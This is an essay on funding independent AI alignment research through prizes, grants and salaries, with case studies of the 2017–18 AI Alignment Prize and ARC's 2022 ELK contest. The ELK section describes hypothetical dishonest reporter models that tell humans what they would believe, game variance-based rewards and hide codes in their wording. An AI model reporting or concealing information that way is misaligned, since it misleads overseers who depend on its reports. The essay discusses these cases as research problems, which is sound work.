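# Prizes, grants and salaries as ways to fund independent AI alignment research

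## How does a prize pay for research differently from a grant or a salary?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Many of the people who do it work for AI companies, and others work for universities and research institutes. Independent researchers work outside these organizations, perhaps living on savings or doing their research in the evenings after an unrelated job. Funders who want more of this research must decide whether to pay before or after the work is done, and most other differences between their options follow from that choice.

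With an inducement prize, a funder announces a goal and a reward in advance, then pays whoever best meets the goal after the work is done. The two best-known alignment prizes took roughly this form: the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–18, and a 2022 prize from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, for ideas on getting an AI to report what it knows. With a retroactive prize, the funder promises nothing in advance, but reviews finished research, usually without taking applications, and rewards the best of it, as the Nobel committees do.

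A funder awards a grant before the work begins, based on a proposal. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) quotes the economists Azoulay and Li, who define research grants as "upfront payments for the delivery of incompletely specified and non-contractable R&D output". The output is "non-contractable" because nobody can write an enforceable contract for a discovery, so a grantee who tries and finds nothing keeps the money. Salaried support is regular pay for a person's time, through a job, fellowship or stipend, whatever the results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American funder of biomedical science, works this way. According to The Scientist's *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced*, it employs its scientists instead of awarding them grants, and each gets $9 million over a renewable seven-year term for salary, benefits and laboratory costs.

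| | When the money arrives | Who bears the risk of failure | What the funder must judge | Whose hours go unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | After the work | Every entrant | A result, against a stated goal | Losing entrants', spent on research |
| Retroactive prize | After the work, with no promise beforehand | The researcher | A result, against no stated goal | Those of everyone the funder passes over |
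| Grant | Before the work | The funder | A plan | Refused applicants', spent on proposals |
| Salaried support | During the work | The funder or employer | A person | Rejected candidates', spent on applying |

### What the work pays

To illustrate the table with invented numbers, suppose a funder offers $5,000 for the best paper on an alignment problem. A researcher would need a month, or 160 hours, to write a serious entry, and she puts her chance of winning at 1 in 8. Her expected pay is $625, or about $3.90 an hour. But she would receive either $5,000 or, with a probability of 7 in 8, nothing. If she spent eight months entering eight such contests, she would still have about a 34% chance of earning nothing.

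Now suppose she applies for a $25,000 grant with an 8% chance of success. The application has an expected value of $2,000 and takes her perhaps five hours. If the funder refuses, she loses those five hours and doesn't start the research. If the funder accepts, the money might cover four months of work, or 640 hours at about $39 an hour. At 8%, she would write twelve or thirteen proposals on average to win one grant. Counting those roughly 60 hours of writing, she would still average more than $35 an hour.

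The ranking is reversed for the funder. If eight equally matched entrants competed for the $5,000 prize, they would do 1,280 hours of research in total, and the funder would pay a tenth of the grant's hourly cost. The rate is this low because the seven entrants who lose are not paid for their work.

Grants can waste a lot of time too, if applications are long or there are many applicants. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a fellowship that pays one researcher for a year and draws 300 applicants, each of whom spends a day applying. A year has around 250 working days, so the applications take more time than the fellowship funds. In the invented grant above, the break-even point is about 51 hours per application. But a losing prize entry at least leaves a piece of research, good or bad, while a losing proposal usually leaves nothing that anyone else can use.

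Because the hourly rate is low, a prize that is formally open to everyone in practice selects for people who have another source of money. Someone with a salary or a year's savings can treat a month's work on an entry as a gamble, or as a hobby with a possible bonus, but someone who needs that month's income to pay rent can't, however good her ideas are.

People enter contests even when they can expect to lose money. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that twenty-six teams together spent more than $100 million pursuing the $10 million X Prize for suborbital spaceflight. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School told Xconomy (2009) that entrants in most competitions "spend way more money than they can make back", and attributed their persistence to status, learning and fun. Those rewards are real, but they don't cover living expenses.

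An investor could take on the researcher's risk by paying her $500 at the start for a claim on whatever her entry wins, which would be $625 on average. She would keep the $500 even if she won nothing. An investor who made the same deal with a hundred entrants in separate contests would spend $50,000 and expect to get back about $62,500. An impact certificate is a tradable version of this claim. Whoever holds the certificate for a piece of work collects what a retroactive funder later pays for it.

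The scheme shifts risk from the researcher to the investor but doesn't increase the prize money, so the researcher now earns about $3.10 an hour for her month of work. Investors also take over the job of judging plans and people from grantmakers, and it is not obvious that they would be better at it. A researcher who has sold her whole claim has no financial reason to try hard, so an investor would sensibly buy only a share. No investor will pay for a claim on a prize that may never be offered, so the scheme depends on precommitment, meaning a funder's binding promise to keep paying prizes for a stated period.

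### Counterfactual work

None of this shows which method gets more good research done. That depends on how much counterfactual work each one funds, meaning research that nobody would have done without the money, or that people would have done only much later. Measuring it requires subtracting what would have happened anyway, which nobody can observe, from what did happen.

A list of good winning entries shows little about how much research a prize caused. Suppose a prize attracts five excellent papers, but three were already in draft when the funder announced it, and the author of a fourth set aside an equally useful project to write it. The net gain is one paper. The prize may also have done good that the list leaves out, if a losing entrant had a useful idea or stayed in the field afterwards. Retroactive prizes are an extreme case, since they cannot cause the work they reward, only later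 work by people who have come to expect more such prizes.

Grants can also fund research that would have happened anyway. The science-policy blog Nintil describes an evaluation of the Pioneer Award, a five-year award from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research that supposedly would not find funding elsewhere. Of the applicants the NIH turned down, 80% still did at least part of the research with other grants or no funding, including 24% who did all of it. For most of these applicants, then, the refusal reduced or delayed the project but did not stop it. They were biomedical scientists, many of whom had laboratories and other grants. An independent alignment researcher who needs the money for living expenses is less likely to continue without it, so a grant should have a larger counterfactual effect, provided the work is good.

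### Whether prizes cause new work

The best historical test of prizes comes from English farm machinery. Brunt and colleagues collected the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, which cover 15,032 competition entries and 1,986 awards. The Society announced most prizes a year ahead, some in money and some as medals, and its engineers then tested the machines, often on working farms. Judges could also reward inventions the Society hadn't asked for. The Society announced 205 silver medals over the period but awarded 498, and the extra medals were retroactive prizes.

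The prizes were too small to cover the cost of developing a machine. On average, a prize covered about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. Yet doubling the total prize money for a type of machine was associated with 7% more entries, and each additional medal with 12% more. Doubling the number of money prizes, at the same average value, was associated with 23% more entries, but raising their value did not attract more. Manufacturers seem to have wanted the Society's endorsement, which they could advertise to farmers.

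The study also counted patents, because more prize entries don't necessarily mean more inventions. Prizes and patents could rise together simply because a society offers prizes in fields that are already booming. Between 1856 and 1872, however, the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle, so it wasn't choosing fields because they were booming. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the field and 18% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%.

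The prizes had no clear effect on the odds that an inventor would switch fields, and patents rose even among inventors who never entered, so the prizes apparently did not simply pull inventors away from other machines. This is about the closest this literature comes to measuring counterfactual work. But Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some inventors may have held back patents until their field's turn, which would inflate the result. The effect on patents was statistically indistinguishable from zero over the whole century and over the shorter period from 1853 to 1880, even though both periods include the rotation years. The abstract reports an effect on patents "especially" under rotation, but the effect was clear only when the rotation years were analysed by themselves.

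Khan offers contrary evidence from a different society, London's Royal Society of Arts. In *Prestige and Profit* (2017, revised June 2026), she matched several thousand of its prizes from 1750 to 1850 with patent records and found that inventors whose work had market value typically took out patents and bypassed the prizes. The two findings may be compatible, because the agricultural society let inventors have both a prize and a patent. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused prizes to patented inventions, which forced inventors to choose.

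The medal result suggests that cheap recognition can achieve much of what expensive purses do, but this may not carry over to alignment. Medals helped winners sell machines. An alignment researcher has no machine to sell, and the nearest equivalent is a job offer, so a prize would need enough standing for employers to care about it. The Society earned its standing by testing machines. Its engineers could measure a plough's pull with a dynamometer, and in 1877 they withheld a gold medal because no sheaf-binding machine worked well enough, then awarded it a year later to an improved one. Alignment has few comparable tests. Khan's result would also have a parallel in alignment if the strongest researchers take laboratory salaries and leave the prizes to everyone else.

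### What rivals do to effort

A prize funder must also decide how many people to let in. More entrants mean that each has a lower chance of winning, and so less reason to try, but also that there are more attempts, one of which may be brilliant. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a platform where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems and software scored the answers. The platform split entrants into rooms of at most 20, and rooms working on the same problem differed in size partly because some people failed to turn up. This made the study close to a random experiment, with 9,661 observations, each of one room tackling one problem.

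Each extra rival lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points, from an average of 283, but barely changed the best score overall. On problems from a single area of knowledge, which tend to have a standard method, each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points, while on problems that mixed several areas, the best score rose by about 2 points.

Later work suggests that more competition doesn't discourage every entrant. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, followed 2,775 contestants through 755 contests and found that most did worse against more rivals, while the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects the earlier theory by showing that a strong entrant who expects a better runner-up has a reason to work harder.

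Open alignment problems clearly belong with the mixed, uncertain kind, which argues for opening a prize to everyone. But TopCoder's contestants had already sat down for a fixed 75 minutes, so the study measures how hard people think once they are competing. It doesn't show whether somebody would give up a month of income to enter. TopCoder also used software to pick out the best answer for almost nothing, while a funder who needs experts to read every entry pays for each additional one. If the experts can't reliably recognise the best idea, much of the benefit of attracting it is lost.

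### What secure funding does

The case for paying researchers in advance for long periods rests heavily on one comparison. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists appointed by HHMI in 1993–95 with 393 similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, who had won early-career prizes. The HHMI scientists had long funding, freedom to change direction and tolerance of early failure, while the NIH grants had short review cycles and fixed deliverables. The study weighted the NIH group to resemble the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed.

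Nintil quotes the article's estimates that HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. We would expect more hits and more flops if security led people to take bigger risks.

Nintil doubts the size of the effect, with good reason. Before appointment, the HHMI scientists already had more than twice as many top-1% papers, on average, as the comparison group. HHMI also interviews its candidates, and the data don't include what the panel learns in those interviews. If the panel can spot people about to do great work, the same pattern would appear even if the money changed nothing. A simpler estimate, which Azoulay and colleagues consider less prone to bias from existing trends, gives 43% instead of 96%. That would still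 be a large effect if it is causal.

In 2023, Myers and Tham surveyed professors at major American research universities. They offered each one a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change the research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Realistic changes of 15 to 30% in size or length changed the chance of choosing any given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to have it last another year. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters mainly through who applies for it. Professors might act differently with real grants, but the survey avoids the selection problem in the HHMI comparison.

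Neither study includes a prize, so neither can show that advance payment works better than payment for results. Both also concern established scientists, whose papers other specialists read and cite within a few years. Alignment research gets less of this scrutiny, so a funder may find it hard to tell a productive risk from a wasted year. The tenure result bears most directly on independent researchers, who have no job to fall back on when a grant ends. If it holds for them, adding a year to a grant will not by itself make them bolder.

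## What did the AI Alignment Prize of 2017–18 achieve, and why did it stop?

The AI Alignment Prize began in November 2017 as a single $5,000 contest. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) announced it on LessWrong, a discussion site used by many alignment researchers, and said they would offer more prizes if this one succeeded. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, a longtime LessWrong contributor, ran the contest without the backing of any organization. Paul Christiano funded it and made the final decision on winners, and the team behind LessWrong 2.0, the relaunched site, helped publicise it.

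Entries had to contain new ideas about how to align smarter-than-human AI and to have first appeared online during the entry period. Length didn't matter, and philosophy or strategy counted as much as technical work. The judging was openly subjective, with no scoring system. The organisers sent comments on some early entries so that the authors could improve them. They also wanted to raise the standing of research published on blogs, so a blog post could compete with an academic paper.

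The first round drew more than 40 entries, which surprised the organizers, and they tripled the payout to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano 2018, *Announcement*). The second round drew 37 entries, and they again paid $15,000 instead of the $10,000 they had promised (Mowshowitz and Slepnev 2018). In July 2018 they reported that only 12 people had entered the third round (Mowshowitz and Slepnev 2018). They suspected that the entry period was too short, so they kept the fourth round open until the end of the year. It drew ten entries. In January 2019 they named the last winners and closed the prize (Mowshowitz and Slepnev 2019, *Announcement*).

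| Round | Entry period | Entries | Paid | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov – 31 Dec 2017 | Over 40 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant ($5,000); Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld ($2,000 each) |
| 2 | 15 Jan – 1 Apr 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter ($5,000 jointly); Garrabrant ($4,000); Stuart Armstrong ($3,000); Kosoy ($2,000); Alex Zhu ($1,000) |
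| 3 | 15 Apr – 30 Jun 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | Kosoy ($7,500); Alexander Turner ($2,500) |
| 4 | 15 Jul – 31 Dec 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | Turner ($7,500); Abram Demski and Garrabrant ($7,500 jointly); Ryan Carey ($2,500); Wei Dai ($2,500) |

The payouts add up to $60,000. LessWrong's wiki page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists a total of $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds also add up to $60,000, so the $50,000 is probably an arithmetic error. The 17 prizes went to 14 people. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared eight of them, worth $38,000.

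### Better odds, fewer entries

One commenter on the closing post objected that the decline should correct itself. When fewer people enter, each has a better chance of winning, which should attract more people, so the number of entries should settle above zero. The figures below allow a rough test of this. The last column counts the comments on the post that opened each round, which are a second measure of interest because authors could submit entries there.

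| Round | Paid per entry | Entries per month | Prizes per 100 entries | Comments on opening post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $375 | 21 | 15 | 78 |
| 2 | $405 | 15 | 14 | 68 |
| 3 | $833 | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| 4 | $2,000 | 2 | 40 | 7 |

Between the first round and the last, the payout per entry rose more than fivefold, while entries per month fell by about 90%. Entrants didn't know the payouts in advance, but they knew the guaranteed minimum and how many entries the previous round had attracted. Someone considering round three could estimate an average payout of about $270 ($10,000 divided by 37), and someone considering round four could estimate $833 ($10,000 divided by 12). The apparent value of entering tripled, yet entries fell from 12 in round three to 10 in round four, which ran more than twice as long.

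A weaker version of the objection still holds. If people write their entries in the last few weeks before a deadline, a longer round won't attract many more entries, and a change from 12 to 10 looks like levelling off. Another commenter in the thread made roughly this point, calling the last two rounds a reasonable steady state for a prize with so little money and prestige. The earlier drop from 37 to 12 may also be exaggerated, because the organisers counted entries in round two and participants in round three, and some people had submitted several pieces. But the number of comments also fell sharply, and there was no sign of a recovery.

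Slepnev expected further decline. He thought that entrants cared more about prestige than money, and that a contest loses prestige as fewer people enter, so each poor round would make the next one worse. We can't tell from four rounds whether he was right or whether the prize would have continued with ten entries each round.

### Why interest faded

Slepnev attributed the high early numbers to novelty. But the monthly rate fell by less than a third between the first and second rounds, then by about two-thirds between the second and third. If novelty were the whole explanation, we would expect the steepest fall after the first round.

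A different explanation in the closing thread fits this timing better. One commenter guessed that about thirty people had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. The commenter had felt this way in round two. First prize in round one went to a blog post, but in round two it went to a 67-page paper by Everitt and Hutter, professional researchers at DeepMind and the Australian National University. The big drop in entries came in the next round. Publicity may also have played a part. The organisers posted a reminder nearly three weeks before the second deadline, when entries were running behind the first round's pace, but LessWrong's list of posts on the prize includes no such reminder for the third or fourth round.

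The prize also paid little for the work involved. A commenter who worked on LessWrong estimated that a winning entry would take about a month. If every entry took that long, the average pay would have been about $2.30 an hour in round one and $12.50 in round four. Slepnev doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and he thought that even ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Others in the thread replied that nobody had tried offering more, and one suggested that there might be a tipping point at which a productive researcher could expect to live on prizes alone. The AI Alignment Prize was far below that point. Its $60,000 over 14 months came to about $51,000 a year, or one modest salary for the whole field. Kosoy won three times and received $11,500. Christiano's nonprofit, ARC, offered much larger sums in 2022.

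Several people who took part said that money wasn't what motivated them. Everitt wrote in a comment on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's second-round results that the recognition mattered more. A reader of the first-round results had started putting effort into alignment because of the prize, but was sure the money wasn't the reason. The reader's best guess was that the contest showed that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. Similarly, in the English farm-machinery contests, extra medals had more effect than more prize money. But the Royal Agricultural Society's reputation gave its medals prestige, which Slepnev thought his prize lacked and couldn't easily get.

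Another commenter still considered the prize a good use of money and thought its main drawback was the time it took up. Someone asked whose time, and nobody answered. Reading and commenting on entries must have been a burden in the first round, but the load was lightest in the last round, so that work doesn't explain why the organisers stopped when they did.

Slepnev's account is more personal. He said he proposed cancelling the prize and the others agreed. He didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making this one grow. He spoke only for himself, but no one in the thread said that the winning work had been poor or that Christiano had run out of money. The last round's winners had impressed the judges so much that they doubled the guaranteed pool.

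### Whose work the prize caused

A prize that attracts few entries can still be worthwhile if it leads to good work that would not have happened otherwise. The best evidence that the AI Alignment Prize did this comes from two first-prize winners.

Garrabrant won round one with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which sorts the ways that optimising a proxy instead of the real goal can go wrong. Asked whether he would have written it without the prize, he replied in a comment on Mowshowitz and colleagues' results that he probably wouldn't have finished it. A draft, about 20% complete, had been in a folder for months. He added that finishing it got him writing in public and led to his later posts. A reader then worked with him to turn part of the taxonomy into a formal paper and entered it in round two.

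Kosoy won round three with an essay on her learning-theoretic agenda, a programme for building a mathematical theory of how agents learn and what they value. She wrote in the closing thread that without the prize she would not have written the essay, or would have written it much later. She disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems, but the prize seemed a good occasion to make an exception. In hindsight, she thought the essay would have been worth writing even without a prize. ALTER, a nonprofit, later offered $50,000, nearly as much as the AI Alignment Prize paid in total, and a possible research job for the best contribution to the agenda by October 2023.

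In both cases, the author already had the ideas, and the prize got them written up. That is useful, since unpublished research rarely helps anyone else, but it is a smaller effect than starting a new line of research. One would expect this from a small prize, because a chance at $5,000 may justify a few days of writing but not several months of research. Both authors also had institutional backing. The announcements listed them under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, later described her as an independent researcher whom MIRI supported, so the money that let her do the research did not come from the prize.

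Turner's case is less clear. His round-three entry proposed whitelisting, which would restrict an AI to side effects on an approved list. He was a student with coursework and a research project on designing molecules, and he worked on whitelisting for 5 to 10 hours a week, on and off over a few months. A second post in the same entry took him about 13 hours. If "a few months" means three, his $2,500 prize came to between $17 and $32 an hour, which is decent pay, though he received it only because he won.

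He doesn't seem to have started the work because of the prize. He developed whitelisting for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley, and then extended it as his final project for a statistics course. When he won again in round four, CHAI (2019) reported it as the success of a former intern. If a financial incentive prompted the original idea, it was probably the prospect of a place at CHAI.

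Other people in the thread reported no effect. One had considered writing more to pursue the prize money but did no extra work. Another had stopped thinking about the contest because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the research anyway. The LessWrong worker went through the list of awards and concluded that every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. Turner pointed out that he was an exception.

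The published affiliations mostly support the complaint. In the first two rounds, $25,000 of the $30,000 went to people the organisers listed under a university, company or research institute. Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, whom they called unaffiliated, received the other $5,000 between them. An affiliation isn't always a salary, as Kosoy's case shows, but the prize clearly didn't mainly support people with no other backing.

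People already disagreed after round two about whether that was a failure. A reader asked what was gained by rewarding a 67-page paper that was obviously in progress before the contest. One reply was evidently from Christiano, since its author mentioned that he would keep any money saved. He wrote that his long-term aim was a world in which people who do good alignment work have plenty of money, and that paying only for work the prize had caused wouldn't serve that aim. It would also give every winner a reason to pretend that the prize had prompted their work, and judges would struggle to tell who was pretending. Others who replied took a similar view, and even the reader who had complained didn't want a formal rule, because people would game it.

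Christiano's point about pretending is a good one, and it also applies to the evidence above, because Garrabrant and Kosoy were talking to people who had just paid them or were likely to run similar prizes. Still, both gave specific and slightly unflattering details, which makes their accounts easier to believe. The weakness of Christiano's position is that a funder with a limited budget has to care about additional work, since money spent on research that a salary has already covered can't go to an unfunded researcher.

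### A longer promise, or a different kind of support

One commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's closing post thought it was far too early to judge the prize. The commenter agreed that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway wastes money in the first few months, but argued that a prize is meant to change people's plans. If a few researchers produce most of the value, the next one has to notice the prize, come to believe it will last, and then become good enough to win it, which could easily take more than a year. In the commenter's view, anyone who expects important new work within six months must think that alignment is fairly easy and that plenty of people can do it. The commenter wanted funders to announce prizes and commit in advance to keep paying them, so that people could start on ideas that take half a year to develop.

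The AI Alignment Prize never tested this. The organisers promised one round at a time, and each of the first three lasted about two and a half months or less. Someone who began a six-month project in January 2018 could not be sure there would be a prize to enter in July. A three-year promise at the prize's average rate would have cost about $150,000, which is not outlandish. Trust is the harder part, as people in the thread acknowledged. Funders have to keep the promise even if they lose interest, and Slepnev lost interest after about a year.

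The record gives some reason to doubt the case for precommitment. By July 2018 the organisers had paid out three times, twice giving more than they had promised, so they were far more credible than in November 2017. Yet the fourth contest drew far fewer entrants than the first. Supporters of precommitment could answer that they care about attracting a few excellent entrants, not about the total number. Turner, who went from a second prize to a first prize within a year, is roughly the kind of person they have in mind. But he was also aiming at a research career, so it's hard to give the prize much of the credit.

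Other commenters wanted to change the design. One suggested accepting nominations, so that authors didn't have to put themselves forward. Another suggested splitting the prize in two. One half would be a conventional honour, meant to raise the field's standing. The other would stay open all year and pay for work as soon as it passed a certain standard, minus any salary, grant or other prize the author had already received for it.

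The deduction answers the complaint about funded winners more neatly than testing whether the prize led to additional work, because a funder can check someone's salary but can't check what they would have done without the prize. Most of the money from the first two rounds would presumably have stayed in the pool. A year-round prize would also free people from rushing to meet a deadline. But it would still favour people with savings, like any prize, and it might have paid Garrabrant nothing for finishing the taxonomy, which is one of the few things we have good reason to think the prize caused.

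Turner's description of how he had worked prompted a more basic change of mind in one person, who replied that a prize for the best work probably wasn't the best use of money, because the greater need was to get more people into the field, and beginners need gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes contest. They suggested something closer to a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Others suggested ways to pay mentors, such as a smaller prize for whoever had helped a new researcher win. The objection was that most people able to mentor were already doing it, and paying them to do more would take them away from their own research. One commenter thought that AI safety camps, where newcomers work on projects together, had been significantly more effective than the prize, but gave no figures.

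Mowshowitz said in the thread that he would write up the lessons of the prize within a month, and asked people to pester him if he didn't. They did so repeatedly, but the post seems never to have appeared, and LessWrong's page on the prize doesn't include one. A commenter proposed a survey of entrants, which could have shown how many of the losing entries were new work and how many of their authors stayed in the field, but nobody seems to have carried it out. In the autumn of 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spent about 16 hours studying whether to launch a very large alignment prize. One of the gaps it identified was that funders lacked basic information about how well the existing safety prizes had worked.

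## What did ARC's 2022 prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge buy, and has the format worked since?

ARC paid out $274,000 in its 2022 contest, more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize had paid over four rounds. ARC asked for ideas on a single problem instead of accepting anything about alignment. That problem, Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), is how to get an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe.

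ARC illustrates ELK with a diamond in a vault. An AI called the predictor receives video from the vault's camera and predicts what the camera will show next. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the lens that shows the untouched diamond, then takes the real one. The predictor may have inferred what the robber is doing, since that helps it predict the video. But the predicted video shows a diamond on its pedestal, so a person who checks only the video will think the diamond is safe.

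To find out what the predictor knows, developers could train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on cases where people know the right answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. A direct translator reports what the predictor knows, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and nobody can label those cases correctly. If the simulator is simpler to learn or faster to run, training will tend to produce it.

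### How ARC judged proposals

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for a training strategy that would work even in the worst case. ARC listed nine features of situations that had defeated its own ideas. In one, the predictor can tell what a person will mistakenly believe before it has worked out the truth. In another, no later check would reveal that anyone had tampered with the camera. ARC offered $5,000 for a proposal that survived the whole list, so that breaking it required a new counterexample. It reserved $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made.

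One family of entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for instance when the predictor's internal state changes. The entrants compared two worlds that produce identical video, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, while a direct translator's answers differ.

A dishonest reporter can also earn that reward. It works out which worlds a human would consider consistent with the video, uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one, and describes it. Its answers then change whenever the internal state changes, but the changes have nothing to do with whether the diamond is there. If simulating a human is much easier than translating, then simulating a human and picking a world at random is still easier than translating. ARC had already listed this trick,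 so the best entries of this kind received only a $1,000 honourable mention.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that a second AI could use, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The reporter can exploit this by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC thought such a loophole was essentially always available, and again gave $1,000. Some entrants closed the loophole by stripping out the wording or by forcing answers to be consistent with one another. To break those versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in facts that nothing else determines, such as events on the dark side of the moon. That was a new pessimistic assumption, so these entries won full prizes.

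The difference between a $1,000 and a $5,000 prize therefore depended on whether ARC's staff thought an assumption was new. In its summary of the results, ARC admitted that it had made fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said it had no time to correct mistakes. One entrant argued in the comments that the counterexample ARC had assigned to his proposal didn't apply. A judge replied that he had misremembered the proposal and might have misunderstood it, and the two were still working out what it meant several long comments later. Experts need a lot of time to judge this kind of work and can still get it wrong.

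ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. About 16% of proposals won a full prize, and 28% won either a prize or an honourable mention. The awards averaged about $1,390 per proposal submitted. If the average entry took 40 hours, ARC paid about $35 an hour, far more than the AI Alignment Prize did.

Early entrants won more on average. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 for the first 30 proposals, or about $2,330 each, against roughly $1,220 for each of the other 167. ARC counted eight winners among the first 30, although its list has only seven names. Sam Marks won the most, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. Later entrants may have been weaker, or they may have faced a higher bar, since the rules required them to answer any counterexample ARC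 had posted by then.

### Few new ideas

Nobody won a $50,000 prize, so by ARC's own scale the contest didn't produce the kind of idea ARC most wanted. ARC said several entries contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The proposals converged more than ARC had expected, with a dozen or so families covering about 90% of them.

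If 197 proposals fall into a dozen families, the hundredth entrant is probably repeating someone else's idea. ARC kept most entries private until the end, which must have made the repetition worse. This weakens the argument, drawn from TopCoder's mixed problems, that more entrants bring more varied attempts.

A small counterexample came before the deadline. David Dalrymple, who received one of the retroactive prizes, estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money, splitting the credit for that half equally between them. Viteri then won $10,000 for a proposal of his own. So people did build on each other's work when they could see it. Ordinary prize rules would have paid only the last person to contribute.

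### New researchers

ARC had said from the start that a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and that it wouldn't reward only new ideas. It invited "dumb" questions and offered feedback on rough outlines. The contest looks better as a training course with cash awards, because an entrant who rediscovers a known approach learns something even if ARC doesn't. One entrant who won nothing in the first batch wrote that he had mostly hit dead ends but had picked up some basics of machine learning.

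ARC's later description of its prizes also fits this view. A footnote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes ARC's earlier prizes as either "more pedagogical or less central" to its agenda. ELK was the focus of ARC's research in early 2022, so the ELK prize was presumably of the more pedagogical kind.

At least two winners went on to do more alignment work. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 alone and shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, now works at ARC and helps to run its 2026 contest. In January 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk and other long-run dangers, gave Marks $26,000 for three people to spend three weeks reviewing alignment research agendas. The fund had already paid, in July 2022, for a retreat where ELK winners could share their work and meet professional researchers. Its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang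 and colleagues, 2023), gives the cost of the retreat as $72,000 in the list of grants but $54,543 in the written evaluation.

Asya Bergal, who evaluated the retreat, thought the case for it was straightforward because the contest had presumably selected people unusually likely to contribute to alignment, and retreats with professionals had a good record of getting people more involved. By this reasoning, much of the contest's value was the list of names it produced, which other funders could use without reading 197 proposals.

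It is unclear how much of this the prize caused. People who can invent a training strategy that gets past ARC's nine conditions already have rare skills and an interest in the subject, and some would have entered the field anyway. Two careers out of several dozen awards are too few to tell, and ARC seems never to have published figures on what the winners or losers did next.

### Where ELK stands

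When the results came out, Mark Xu of ARC put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. He said nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't revealed a fundamental obstacle.

Nobody seems to have found a full solution since. Some researchers have used grants to work on easier versions of the problem. In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave four people $167,480 to extend a method for finding a direction corresponding to truth inside a model. The grant's evaluator, Thomas Larsen, thought the method might help developers notice deception, but expected it to fail once they trained a model against it.

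In 2025 ARC reoriented its research around a new goal, which is to predict a network's behaviour from its internals more accurately than random testing can. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes this goal as more concrete than ARC's earlier ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains the hope that developers would estimate the probability that a model fails catastrophically, even if it has never failed in a test, and then train the model to lower that estimate. The worry is still that an AI's visible behaviour may hide something its internals would reveal, but the new goal involves a number that a computer can check.

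### A bigger headline prize

The AI Alignment Awards ran from late 2022 to May 2023 with money from the large foundation Open Philanthropy. Like ARC's prize, they relied on expert judgment, but they doubled the top prize to $100,000. According to the announcement, most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000. Entrants wrote up to 500 words on either goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, or how to build an AI that doesn't resist being shut down.

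The contest drew 118 submissions, fewer than ARC's, even though it stayed open longer. The AI Alignment Awards organisers gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000, and reported five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Including the honourable mentions, that is about $560 per submission. The contests differed in more than their top prizes, since ARC had explained its problem in far more detail, but the result is consistent with the English farm-machinery contests, where offering more prizes attracted entries but offering bigger ones didn't.

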